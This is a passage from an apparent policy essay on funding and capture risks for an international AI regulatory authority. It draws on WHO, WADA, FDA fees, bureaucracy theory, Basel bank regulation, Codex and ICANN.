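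Withholding payment also hurt the United States, because a country that doesn't pay automatically loses its seats on WADA's governing bodies, according to International Business Times' *US Withholds $3.6 Mln Payment To WADA After No Audit*. The American drug policy director had told the Senate Commerce Committee about being "dismayed" in 2021 to find no American on the executive committee, so the seat evidently mattered. But American athletes can compete whether or not their government pays, as the head of the US anti-doping agency pointed out in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*. An AI treaty could set a harsher penalty by refusing licences to developers from countries that don't pay, though the authority might not dare to use it against a state that could leave the treaty.

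### Gifts with instructions

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends much more on donations than on dues. Voluntary contributions made up 83 percent of its $3.1 billion revenue in 2025, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026). Donors gave $2.5 billion of these contributions for its main programme budget, but only 8 percent of that money was fully flexible or tied just to a broad theme. They earmarked the rest, roughly three-quarters of WHO's total revenue.

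Earmarking can leave an organisation short of money even when it appears well funded. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that by March 2025, counting expected gifts, the core budget was 96 percent funded. But the priority that includes most disease-specific programmes had 108 percent of its planned money, while health emergencies had 62 percent, so the money was divided quite differently from the budget member states had approved. WHO was also $317 million short for salaries, mainly because it couldn't move earmarked money to where it was needed.

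The American withdrawal, announced in January 2025, reduced both WHO's dues and its voluntary gifts. WHO cut the dues it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million and lost $259 million in unspent American gifts. It then reduced its next two-year budget by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and its workforce shrank by nearly 10 percent. A state has less leverage over WHO after leaving than while threatening to leave, but the directors of other international bodies now know how much they could lose if the United States left.

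The political scientist Erin Graham has studied how earmarked funding moves control from the members to individual donors. When members pay for everything through dues, they decide together how to spend the money, and a state that disagrees with the decision still owes its share. With earmarked funding, each donor makes its own agreement with the staff. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham calls the result an "increasingly bilateral United Nations". By 2012, earmarked money made up 30 percent of contributions to all multilateral organisations and 70 percent of those to UN agencies, according to figures from Graham's research in the Bretton Woods Project's *Global governance and development* (2026).

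Graham traces part of this change to 1967, when the UN Development Programme lifted its ban on earmarks. Lifting the ban seemed a technical matter, and its full effects took decades to appear. The authority's founders could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a government offered $50 million for extra inspections, but only in the region where its main rival keeps its data centres. Enforcement would be lopsided even if every finding was accurate, just as it would be if the authority's intelligence came from only one alliance.

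If earmarks were banned, some donors would give less. Graham, in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, expects any rebalancing to reduce the money passing through the UN. According to WHO, its members have instead chosen to raise dues from 16 percent of the budget in 2020–21 to half of the core budget by 2030–31. This should reduce the influence of individual donors, but it makes WHO more vulnerable to large members that don't pay their dues.

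### Pleasing a powerful state without being asked

A state may not need to threaten anyone. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, model a body like the World Bank, where a secretariat recommends projects and the member states approve or reject them. The secretariat doesn't care whether a project is good or whom it pleases. It only wants approvals. Preparing a recommendation costs it c, approval brings it a benefit of ψ, and rejection costs it a further ρ in lost reputation. If p is the chance of approval, the secretariat recommends a project when

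pψ − c − (1 − p)ρ ≥ 0

which is the same as

p ≥ (c + ρ) / (ψ + ρ)

If c is 1, ψ is 5 and ρ is 3, for example, the secretariat needs at least an even chance of approval.

A project's chance of approval depends on the most powerful state. Suppose that state has 20 percent of the votes and approval takes a simple majority. A project it supports needs only 37.5 percent of the remaining votes, but a project it opposes needs 62.5 percent. The secretariat will therefore recommend some mediocre projects that the powerful state likes and drop equally mediocre ones that it doesn't. Malis and colleagues call this "shading". An earlier draft of the paper, *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (2021), notes that the powerful state has made "no request, explicit or implicit".

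In this model, the bias in the secretariat's recommendations comes from votes. The other members tolerate it partly because the powerful state pays a large part of each project's cost. If that share falls, they become choosier and the secretariat recommends fewer projects of every kind.

Better evidence reduces the shading. If the secretariat could show exactly how good each project was, the other members would vote on the merits and the powerful state's preferences would stop mattering. But that state might then leave, so Malis and colleagues conclude that the secretariat can't be too expert if everyone is to stay. This would be a problem for an AI authority, which needs as much expertise as it can get. However, the main version of their model assumes that the powerful state cares only about its political gains. A government that feared an AI catastrophe would have a reason to stay in an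 expert organisation even when it lost a vote.

The research they cite fits the model. The World Bank, for instance, pays out faster to countries aligned with the United States. But direct pressure could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that staff anticipate what Washington wants. American influence also has clear limits. Between 1992 and 1996, US representatives voted against development bank loans on environmental grounds more than 100 times, and the boards approved nearly all of those loans anyway.

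The illustrative authority would have two powerful states, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose the director proposes penalties, the board approves them by simple majority, and the United States and China have 20 percent of the votes each:

| Position of the two states | Share of the remaining votes needed for a penalty |
|---|---|
| Both support it | 17 percent |
| One supports it, one opposes it | 50 percent |
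| Both oppose it | 83 percent |

When the American and Chinese governments disagree, their votes cancel out and the other members decide. A director who hated losing votes could still bring a well-founded case against a company from either country, as long as the other country's government supported it. The same director would rarely bring a case that both governments opposed, even with good evidence, and neither government would have to ask for it to be dropped.

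### Fees from the companies being regulated

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. An applicant owes the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug, so a rejection doesn't directly cost the agency money. Instead, the industry has influence because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how quickly it will review applications and what the fees will pay for. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

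Reviews became faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the typical approval time for a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter, whose definition of capture appeared earlier, and three colleagues concluded in 2003 that reviews sped up because the FDA had more staff, and that the source of the money made little difference.

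It is less clear whether the decisions got worse. Safety problems led manufacturers to withdraw 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after, a small difference. But in 2008 Carpenter and two other researchers reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it. A fuller study in 2012 again linked approvals just before the deadline to later safety problems. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved at least 140,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000.

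Together, these studies suggest that industry money made the FDA faster and somewhat less careful near deadlines, but they don't show that it bought approvals. The loss of care should worry an AI authority more than it worries the FDA, because the authority couldn't recall a dangerous model as regulators can recall a drug.

### Dues, a chip levy or licence fees?

Suppose the illustrative authority needs $1 billion a year. The figures below are invented, but they show whose displeasure would cost it a lot of money under each funding arrangement.

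| Source of the $1 billion | Who could cut it off | What an unwelcome decision might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dues: the United States and China pay $400 million each, other states $200 million | Either of the two states | $400 million if one stops paying |
| A levy of 0.25 percent on $400 billion of AI chip sales | The few states where chipmakers are based | $100 million if tighter limits reduce chip sales by a tenth |
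| Fees of $20 million for each of 50 licences | Developers, if they act together | $200 million if a developer with ten licences stops applying |

Dues would give the two largest states a financial threat on top of the power they already have. Each could save $400 million by not paying, and the authority would lose two-fifths of its income.

Under a levy, the money would arrive unless a government deliberately stopped collecting it, and no single AI developer could reduce it much. But the authority would benefit financially from higher chip sales, which is awkward for a body that may need to close data centres. Chipmakers and their home governments would also gain influence, on top of the leverage they already have over chip supplies.

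Licence fees would distort the authority's rules more than its individual decisions. If developers paid when they applied, the authority would lose no money at first by refusing a licence, and an unhappy developer could not apply to a rival regulator instead. But the authority would earn more by requiring licences for smaller training runs, less by banning runs that it now licenses, and nothing under a complete ban. It might therefore regulate small developers too heavily and large ones too lightly.

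The levy looks like the best of the three, especially if the authority built up a reserve large enough to survive a year or two without levy income. An endowment would offer more protection. The IMF, which relied heavily on interest from its loans, had to cut hundreds of jobs in 2008 when few countries wanted to borrow. It later set up an endowment with profits from selling gold.

### An authority that nobody can starve

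Financial independence also removes a way to discipline an authority that has gone wrong. Whether withholding money from WADA looks like bullying or accountability depends on whether the agency handled the swimmers' cases properly. An authority with its own income could ignore such pressure even when it was justified, and with no court above the authority, its members would have few other ways to correct it. Its officials might enlarge their own budgets, or its leaders might buy support from the states that elect them, as leaders of FIFA, football's world governing body, have done with payments to its members.

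The authority could separate what it collects from what it may spend. The levy would come in automatically, but the board would vote on a spending limit each year, and last year's limit would still apply if the board couldn't agree. Any surplus beyond the reserve would reduce the next year's levy, so neither the staff nor the member states would gain from collecting too much. Cutting the budget of a badly run authority would then take a majority of the board, so one angry government couldn't do it alone.

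## Could the authority's own officials become its ruling class?

A board can use the budget to discipline its staff only if its members can tell good work from bad. The authority's officials would know far more about AI, the developers and their own costs than the governments that employed them. They could use that advantage to capture the authority from the inside, running it for their own benefit even if no company or state had ever influenced them.

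### How servants become leaders

The sociologist Robert Michels expected something like this in any large organisation. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), which reprints parts of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, describes how it happened in European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War. These organisations were a hard test of his theory, because their members believed in equality and at first controlled their officials closely. The chief of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and a written mandate signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Some English unions chose delegates by lot.

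These methods stopped working as the organisations grew. Ten thousand people can't debate every decision, so they delegate, and the work soon becomes too complicated for somebody picked at random. Unions began to test would-be secretaries on law and letter-writing, and from 1906 a party school in Berlin trained socialist officials. Officials learned how to apply the rules, when to propose a motion and how to word a question to get the answer they wanted. Committees settled the important questions in private while members received only summary reports, and most members were glad to leave the work to somebody else.

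By then party members could not easily dismiss their leaders, because nobody else knew the job. Michels wrote that "the leader's principal source of power is found in his indispensability." Leaders took advantage of this by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after disagreeing with party members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. Michels's general claim, that a small group of officials comes to rule every large organisation, is now known as the iron law of oligarchy.

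The authority would start closer to this outcome than the socialists did, because it would need specialists from its first day. The board might read every licence file in the first year, but once there were 300 applications a year it would read staff summaries instead. A diplomat might sit on the board for three years, while the chief examiner stayed for twenty and remembered the reason for every rule. If that examiner threatened to resign over a dangerous model, few boards would risk losing them.

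The IAEA generally limits its professional staff to about seven years of service, which makes it harder for anyone to become indispensable. The agency also loses experience, and an AI examiner who had to leave after seven years would probably hope for a job at a frontier developer.

### The printers who kept replacing their leaders

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. It had two permanent parties, which contested regular elections and sometimes removed each other from office. Lipset (1988) recalled that the union seemed to contradict Michels's theory. He studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman in the early 1950s, using a survey of 434 New York printers, and they published *Union Democracy* in 1956.

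Several conditions made this possible. Printers were skilled and educated, and the union's officials earned hardly more than its members, so losing an election did little to lower a leader's standard of living. Local branches ran much of their own business, so the opposition could build support there. Printers also spent their free time together in clubs, where they heard about union affairs and future leaders got some practice. But according to Langford (2015), in *Union Democracy as a Foundation for a Participatory Society*, Lipset and his co-authors thought these conditions so peculiar that they ended up almost as pessimistic as Michels. A 1989 study found that even the printers had drifted towards oligarchy.

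*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) describes a sturdier exception, the union of dockworkers on the American West Coast. It had no permanent parties and its members were not highly educated, yet it stayed democratic even after shipping containers eliminated many of their jobs. The dockworkers vote directly on contracts and strikes, can easily recall their leaders, and have traditionally met every day in a union hall where work is shared out. So Michels found a strong tendency, but he was wrong to think it inevitable. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that Michels had described members losing control without giving equal attention to their repeated efforts to win it back.

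Few of the conditions in the printers' union would hold at the authority. It would be a single worldwide body with no self-governing branches, and most governments could not do the examiners' work themselves, whereas any printer could do a union official's old job. The American and Chinese governments would be the nearest thing to two parties, since each would have its own experts and a motive to expose officials who favoured the other. That check would last only as long as both governments kept watching the officials.

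### Niskanen's bureau

Michels explains how officials gain control, and the economist William Niskanen theorized about what they do with it. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that officials want the largest possible budget, because pay, promotion and prestige tend to grow with it. In his model, the bureau is the only supplier of its service, and its sponsor (here the board) knows what the service is worth but not what it costs. The bureau can therefore make the sponsor a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

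Suppose Q inspections a year are worth aQ − bQ² to the board, so that each one adds less than the one before, and each costs c. A fully informed board would stop when one more inspection was worth exactly what it cost:

a − 2bQ = c

Q = (a − c) / 2b

The bureau would not stop there. The board will pay at most the whole value of the inspections, and the bureau has to cover its costs, so it expands until the two are equal:

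aQ − bQ² = cQ

Q = (a − c) / b

This is twice the efficient number. If a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, with money in thousands of dollars, the efficient number is 20 inspections, which cost $1.2 million and are worth $1.6 million. The bureau carries out 40, which cost $2.4 million and are worth $2.4 million. The last inspection costs $60,000 and is worth only about $20,000, but the board pays for it because it has to accept or reject the whole package.

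The doubling holds only if a is no greater than 2c. Total value peaks at Q = a/2b, and the board won't pay more for inspections beyond that point. If each inspection cost $40,000 instead of $60,000, the efficient number would be 30, but the bureau would stop at 50 rather than double it to 60. It would receive $2.5 million for work that cost $2 million, leaving its officials $500,000 to spend as they liked.

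Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials care about this spare money as well as about output, since they can't enjoy money they have to spend on inspections. If spare money is all they want, they choose the efficient number of inspections, where the gap between value and cost is widest. In the original example, they would carry out 20 inspections, charge $1.6 million and spend the extra $400,000 on more staff, better offices and travel. Niskanen later accepted much of this criticism.

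The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy went further in 1991, arguing that senior officials gain little from a large total budget, much of which goes to contractors and other agencies. They would rather do interesting work in a small, elite office close to power and leave the routine work to others. A director with these tastes might hand all the inspections to contractors and keep the decisions on thresholds and exemptions. The authority would look lean, but its senior officials would have more power than those Niskanen described.

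Tests have given the original model limited support. André Blais and Stéphane Dion, who edited a collection of studies of it in 1991, concluded that officials usually ask for bigger budgets, but found much weaker evidence that they get them or gain personally from growth. Legislatures also have defences that Niskanen left out. They can ask an agency what 10, 20 or 30 inspections would cost, or get a price from another agency. The authority's board could ask for costs at different levels of inspection, but it would have no other agency to approach.

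Extra inspections are wasteful only if the board values inspections correctly. Governments may undervalue them, perhaps because they care little about harm to foreigners or to people not yet born. If the true value of a were 140 instead of 100, the efficient number of inspections would be 40, the number the greedy bureau provides.

### Who watches an international official?

The economist Roland Vaubel has argued since the 1980s that these problems are worse in international organisations. The chain of delegation from voters to officials is longer, so officials who gain from expansion face little resistance. Free riding also weakens supervision, because a state that pays 1 percent of the budget gets only 1 percent of what a better audit would save. The states that pay the most are therefore the best supervisors, but their influence over the authority is also a danger.

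Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007), in *Staff growth in international organizations*, looked for signs of this in 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001. Staff grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year, and the number of member states by 2.5 percent. In their main estimate, a 10 percent increase in membership was associated with about 14 percent more staff. They expected such a pattern if each state becomes less inclined to supervise as membership grows.

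The result is fragile. Staff and membership both rose for decades, and two rising series can look connected when they aren't. The working-paper version, *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), reports that after allowing for this, staff no longer grew significantly faster than membership. Many organisations also took on more work. The IAEA's staff grew from 661 in 1964 to 2,136 in 2000, while its membership rose from 82 to 130. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and gave the agency nuclear sites to inspect in many more countries, and the analysis did not adjust for that.

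Their figures also show that governments can restrain the growth. It slowed from 4.6 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterwards, mostly because of pressure from the United States. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had lost more than 40 percent of its staff by 1999.

There is better evidence that officials' incentives distort what they work on. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (Dreher and Lang, 2016) describes research by Christopher Kilby on the World Bank, whose staff are under pressure to make new loans. He found that the bank assigned too few people to supervise existing projects, where a little more supervision would have produced benefits worth about 100 times its cost. An AI authority would make the equivalent mistake if it announced new inspection programmes without checking whether developers were complying with last year's licences.

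Hawkins, Lake and colleagues compared many organisations in *Delegation under anarchy* and concluded that it is "not inherently more difficult" to design effective delegation internationally than within a country. In both settings, those who delegate can screen officials before appointing them, monitor their work and punish them. They also distinguish discretion, which states grant on purpose, from autonomy, which is the freedom officials still have after all the controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Heldt (2022) notes in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* that states have strengthened their oversight as they transferred more power, partly because they thought some officials had overstepped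 their mandates.

This is a good answer to the claim that all international bodies run out of control. But Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a grant of power that the principal can revoke, and the authority's power would be unusually hard to revoke. If its members dissolved it, large training runs could resume within weeks. A threat to dissolve it would be hard to believe, for the same reason that Michels's socialists could not dismiss their leaders.

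### An enforcer paid to find danger

The authority's budget would depend on how dangerous its members thought AI was, and they would get much of their information from the authority. In Niskanen's model, if officials persuaded the board that a was 110 when it was really 100, the bureau could carry out 50 inspections instead of 40. The public would then pay $3 million for inspections worth $2.5 million.

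Exaggeration would be hard to detect, because an enforcer can report a year without disasters whether it prevented them or guarded against an imaginary threat. Officials may also believe their own exaggerations. In September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, American intelligence agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The true figure was probably four. Air Force analysts may well have believed their estimate, but it also supported the case for the additional missiles and bombers their service wanted.

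Officials don't always exaggerate the danger. UN inspectors' jobs depended on suspicion of Iraq, yet before the 2003 invasion they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Their incentives were mixed, since they also asked for months more to finish the work. At an AI authority, companies and their home governments would press staff to play down the danger, so the net bias could go either way. As a precaution, a separate body could estimate the risk, with a budget that did not rise when its estimates did.

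Officials could also look for new work for the authority. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, traced this pattern in 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements show what work staff were hired to do. Senior officials often started the expansion themselves. Two former leaders of the IMF said in interviews that in quiet times it would "need to look for other things to do", such as climate and health. But organisations moved into climate or AI only when their most powerful member cared about the subject, and they retreated when that member lost interest. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, organisations dominated by the United States did less work on climate.

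This makes officials look more like courtiers than a ruling class. That is only partly reassuring, because the easiest way for the authority's staff to expand their role would be to offer its two strongest members something both wanted. Both governments might, for example, welcome more power to see what private citizens run on their own computers. Liu studied organisations as if each had one dominant member, so we can only guess how officials would behave with two. Restraint in the authority's first years would not settle the matter either, since Dreher and Lang cite an argument that staff tend to read their mandate narrowly at first.

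Closing the authority might be harder than limiting it. If researchers found a reliable way to make powerful models safe, the ban would no longer be necessary, but the people best qualified to confirm this would be the examiners, who would lose their jobs as a result. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only about half of the international economic organisations she studied were fully alive. About 10 percent were dead, and nearly 40 percent were "zombies" that still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Disagreement among member states can also keep a body open. The UN's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, but the Security Council did not close their commission until June 2007, largely because its members disagreed about how to certify that Iraq had no banned weapons.

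The founding treaty could make the authority expire every ten years unless its members renewed it, so that officials had to argue for their jobs instead of keeping them until somebody abolished the authority. If renewal required every member to agree, one government that wanted to train a forbidden model could end the ban by voting no. If it required only a majority, officials would need to keep just over half the members happy, and FIFA's leaders have shown how to do that with an organisation's own money.

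## What happened at the Basel Committee, Codex Alimentarius and ICANN?

Budgets, staff and private evidence are all ways to influence a regulator, but that doesn't show how often anyone succeeds. The Basel Committee, Codex Alimentarius and ICANN offer a more direct test. They make rules for most of the world, in technical fields where a few companies have a lot at stake.

| Body | What it decides | Who decides | How outsiders take part |
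|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Safety standards for banks, mainly how much capital they need | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, unanimously | Written comments on draft rules, and private contact with officials |
| Codex Alimentarius Commission | Standards for food safety and labelling | Nearly 190 members, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote | Observers can speak but not vote, and governments can put company staff in their delegations |
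| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Which internet domains exist, such as .org, and on what terms companies run them | A board with 16 voting directors, though staff negotiate the contracts | Public comments, seats on policy groups, and complaints to an independent review panel |

None of the three has an enforcer's coercive power. The Basel Committee says its decisions "have no legal force" (*Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026), although more than 100 countries wrote Basel II, its second set of rules, into law. Codex standards are voluntary, but a country with stricter rules may have to defend them at the World Trade Organization. ICANN works through contracts and has no power over anyone who hasn't signed one.

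### Whose side do bank regulators take?

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators want them to, because they could use the money more profitably elsewhere. For a very large bank, even a tiny cut in the requirement can be worth billions.

The Basel Committee negotiates in secret and has never taken a formal vote. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, therefore relied partly on leaks to work out where regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan stood on 30 issues in Basel II and its successor, Basel III. The trade publication Risk.net had reported what individual regulators were arguing for, apparently because people inside the talks had told its journalists. The researchers combined these reports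 with parliamentary records and other documents, then compared the regulators' positions with the written comments of each country's largest banks, which they call national champions.

The researchers scored the banks' comments on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Each step towards opposition by the champions raised the chance that their own regulator opposed the rule by about 30 percentage points. Small banks had no such effect once the researchers controlled for the champions' positions.

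In the raw counts, regulators never opposed a rule that their champions accepted. The champions objected 119 times. Their regulator took their side in 28 of the 36 cases where they objected more strongly than their foreign rivals did, but in only 8 of the 83 cases where the rivals objected just as much.

Banks usually won their regulator's support when they could say a rule favoured foreigners, but nearly always lost when they complained only about its cost. Likewise, a frontier developer would probably get further with its own government by arguing that a limit on training runs would help a rival country than by complaining about the expense.

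These counts are approximate. When the researchers found no record of a regulator's view, they assumed the regulator was in favour or indifferent, so they may have missed some quiet opposition.

### Capture or national interest?

A regulator who sides with the country's biggest bank might be doing it a favour, or might believe that the country needs the bank to do well. Haselmann and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in two ways.

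The first was to compare countries. Regulators followed the champions just as closely in countries where small banks had a larger share of the market. If they had cared mainly about the stability of their own financial system, they should have followed the champions less closely there.

The second was to look at regulators' careers. The researchers collected about 1,500 speeches from 2009 to 2016 and used software to score how favourably each speaker talked about regulation. In the six months after the committee published a draft rule that a country's champions opposed, that country's regulators were about 5 percentage points less likely to sound favourable than in the six months before. Their tone on unrelated economic subjects didn't change. On issues that divided the champions of different countries, regulators who had worked at a large bank for more than five years followed the champions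 more closely than other regulators.

Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank reversed his position on output floors, which limit how far a bank can cut its capital requirement by using its own risk models. In October 2015 he called them "a reasonable approach". By November 2016, avoiding such a floor was one of two German priorities he listed for the talks.

Neither test is conclusive. The collapse of one giant bank can do more damage than the failure of many small ones with the same total lending, so a regulator who cared only about stability might still listen to the giant bank. A former banker may simply share bankers' beliefs, which is the cultural capture Kwak described. Haselmann and colleagues say they can't clearly separate the explanations, though they think the influence of large banks is the most likely.

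The Basel Committee expects its members to promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests". Even a regulator who defends a national champion out of patriotism is ignoring the risk to everyone else. An AI authority's board could fail in the same way while every member honestly serves their own country.

### How large banks came to measure their own risk

The first Basel accord, from 1988, required banks to hold capital worth 8 percent of their assets, after adjusting for risk. The adjustments were crude. For example, a loan to a very secure company counted the same as a retail customer's overdraft. In 1998 the committee announced a review, and in 1999 it said the new rules should at least maintain the overall level of capital. But Basel II, published in 2004, let the most sophisticated banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and therefore how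 much capital they needed.

*Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall 2009) calls this regulatory capture. The large banks' lobby, the Institute of International Finance, began pressing for the use of banks' own models in November 1997, ten months before the committee announced its review. Regulators were sceptical at first, and Bank of England staff spoke of "significant hurdles" in September 1998. By 2001 the institute could name seven areas in which the committee had adopted its recommendations, including the use of banks' own models. A former chairman of the committee had helped to found the institute, and the chairman who presided over the work on Basel II had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank.

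Lall thinks timing mattered more than money. The large banks heard about the review first and helped draft the proposals, and each early decision made the next one harder to reverse. Smaller banks and developing countries joined after the main choices had been made. The committee's meetings were closed and left no public record, and its agreements had no separate ratification stage at which a parliament could reject them.

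The results were good for the large banks. A year before the committee published the accord, a US regulator estimated that capital at American banks using the most advanced method would fall by 18 to 29 percent on average. A later study by the committee projected a fall of 7.1 to 26.7 percent for banks using that method and a rise of 1.7 percent for banks using the standard one. This evidence comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the committee stated its public purpose in advance and then moved away from it after a deliberate industry campaign.

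Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations using archives and interviews with participants, and came to a different conclusion. Young agrees that the lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that this access did not always give them influence and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young (2010), in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. Conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and no single condition guaranteed success.

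*Asymmetric influence in global banking regulation* (Goldbach, 2015) counts the proposals that each group succeeded or failed in getting into Basel II. Banks that operated internationally succeeded with 17 and failed with 26. American regulators did a little better, with 18 successes and 18 failures. However, the count gives every proposal equal weight, and permission to use their own models may have been worth more to the large banks than all 26 proposals they lost.

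So Young is right that banks didn't control the process, but Lall has the better explanation of its most valuable result. The public was almost certainly better off with Basel II than with no capital rules at all, which would make this weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms. Lall also blames Basel II for the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that banks had been adjusting to it since 2004. This claim is harder to accept, because the crisis began in the United States, which had hardly started to apply the accord.

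Lall's prediction about Basel III was too pessimistic. In 2010 the committee raised the minimum for common equity, the safest form of capital, from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, and added a 2.5 percent buffer. The banks still had their lobby and contacts, but governments had just rescued many of them with public money, and voters were paying attention.

### Where Basel III stands now

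The Basel Committee agreed on the last parts of Basel III in 2017, and its members are still putting them into effect. It said in March 2026 that about 75 percent of them had implemented the standards or would do so shortly. But only about a third of members had every revised standard fully in place at the end of September 2025, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

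In 2023 US regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by 16 percent for affected banks, and the following year they considered a 9 percent increase for the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 they instead proposed a package that would cut requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 percent. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, calls the package industry-friendly and says that a groundswell of opposition defeated the earlier plan. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new one also includes changes to stress tests and to a surcharge on the largest banks.

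The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to put the package out for comment. Michael Barr, who had led the earlier attempt, dissented and said the United States could adopt Basel III without materially weakening its capital rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, in *Bowman*).

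This could be capture at the national stage, after the industry had failed to stop the rules at the global stage. It could also reflect the arrival of a new president in the meantime, or Bowman's argument that excessive requirements have restricted credit and pushed lending towards less regulated companies. Capital would still be substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

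Small banks, which had little influence over regulators' positions in Basel, would get a cut of 7.8 percent, more than the largest banks would. The Fed says this reflects small banks' more traditional lending. It may also help that they operate in almost every congressional district, as did the truckers who blocked the White House's freight plan in 1971.

### Who speaks at Codex?

Codex is much less secretive than the Basel Committee, and researchers can count who takes part. Using documents from 2016 to 2023, *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* counted the participants in the committee that wrote guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, which show shoppers at a glance how healthy a food is.

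Industry representatives made up 16.1 percent of state delegation members and 84.2 percent of observers. Civil society groups representing public health made up only 12.2 percent of observers. Officials from ministries other than health, such as trade or agriculture, accounted for 59.8 percent of state delegations.

Companies and their associations supported positive messages, such as "low in salt", and opposed warnings that a food was high in sugar. They also asked for exemptions for products such as sports foods and baby foods. Public health groups wanted simple labels that would support health goals and prevent misleading marketing.

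The guidelines that Codex adopted in 2021 gave industry only part of what it wanted. They set out general principles and let each government choose its own labelling system and make it compulsory. Countries such as Chile and Mexico can therefore keep the warnings that companies dislike, but the guidelines don't encourage other countries to adopt them. Industry did better on exemptions, since the guidelines exclude infant formula and some other special foods.

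This is weak evidence of capture. Observers can't vote, so an industry could send 84 percent of them and still lose. The 16.1 percent inside state delegations may matter more, because they can influence a government's position before the meeting. But nobody knows what the text would have looked like without them. Governments that wanted to protect food exports might have written something similar.

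### The price of a .org name

Many charities use web addresses that end in .org. The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit owned by another nonprofit, the Internet Society, runs the list of these names under a contract with ICANN. Until 2019 the contract limited increases in the registry's wholesale price, then $9.93 a year for each name, to 10 percent a year.

In March 2019 ICANN published a draft of a new contract without this cap. It received more than 3,000 comments, nearly all of them opposed, but its staff signed the contract in June anyway. ICANN argued that the terms matched its standard contract for newer domains, and that owners could renew their names for up to ten years before any price increase took effect. The old cap was also fairly loose, since ten increases of 10 percent would have taken the price to almost $26. But with about 10 million .org names, an extra dollar on each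 would bring the registry $10 million a year while costing the typical owner a dollar, which is the imbalance that Olson thought would keep the losers quiet.

In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. A former chief executive of ICANN had advised Ethos. Charities and digital rights groups campaigned against the sale, and members of Congress asked questions about it. Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10 percent a year for eight years, but this didn't satisfy its critics.

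In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a nonprofit based in the state, wrote to its board urging it to reject the sale. The board did so two weeks later, objecting that the registry would have to serve investors' interests and would take on $360 million of debt. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, although the board had been under pressure for months.

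Meanwhile, Namecheap, which sells domain names to the public, had challenged the removal of the price caps on .org and .info. In December 2022 an independent review panel ruled that ICANN had violated its own bylaws and articles of incorporation, according to CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP*. The panel recommended that the board take a more informed approach to such decisions. The ruling concerned how ICANN had made the decision and didn't establish that the registries had captured ICANN. It also didn't restore the caps, and by then the new contracts had been running for three and a half years.

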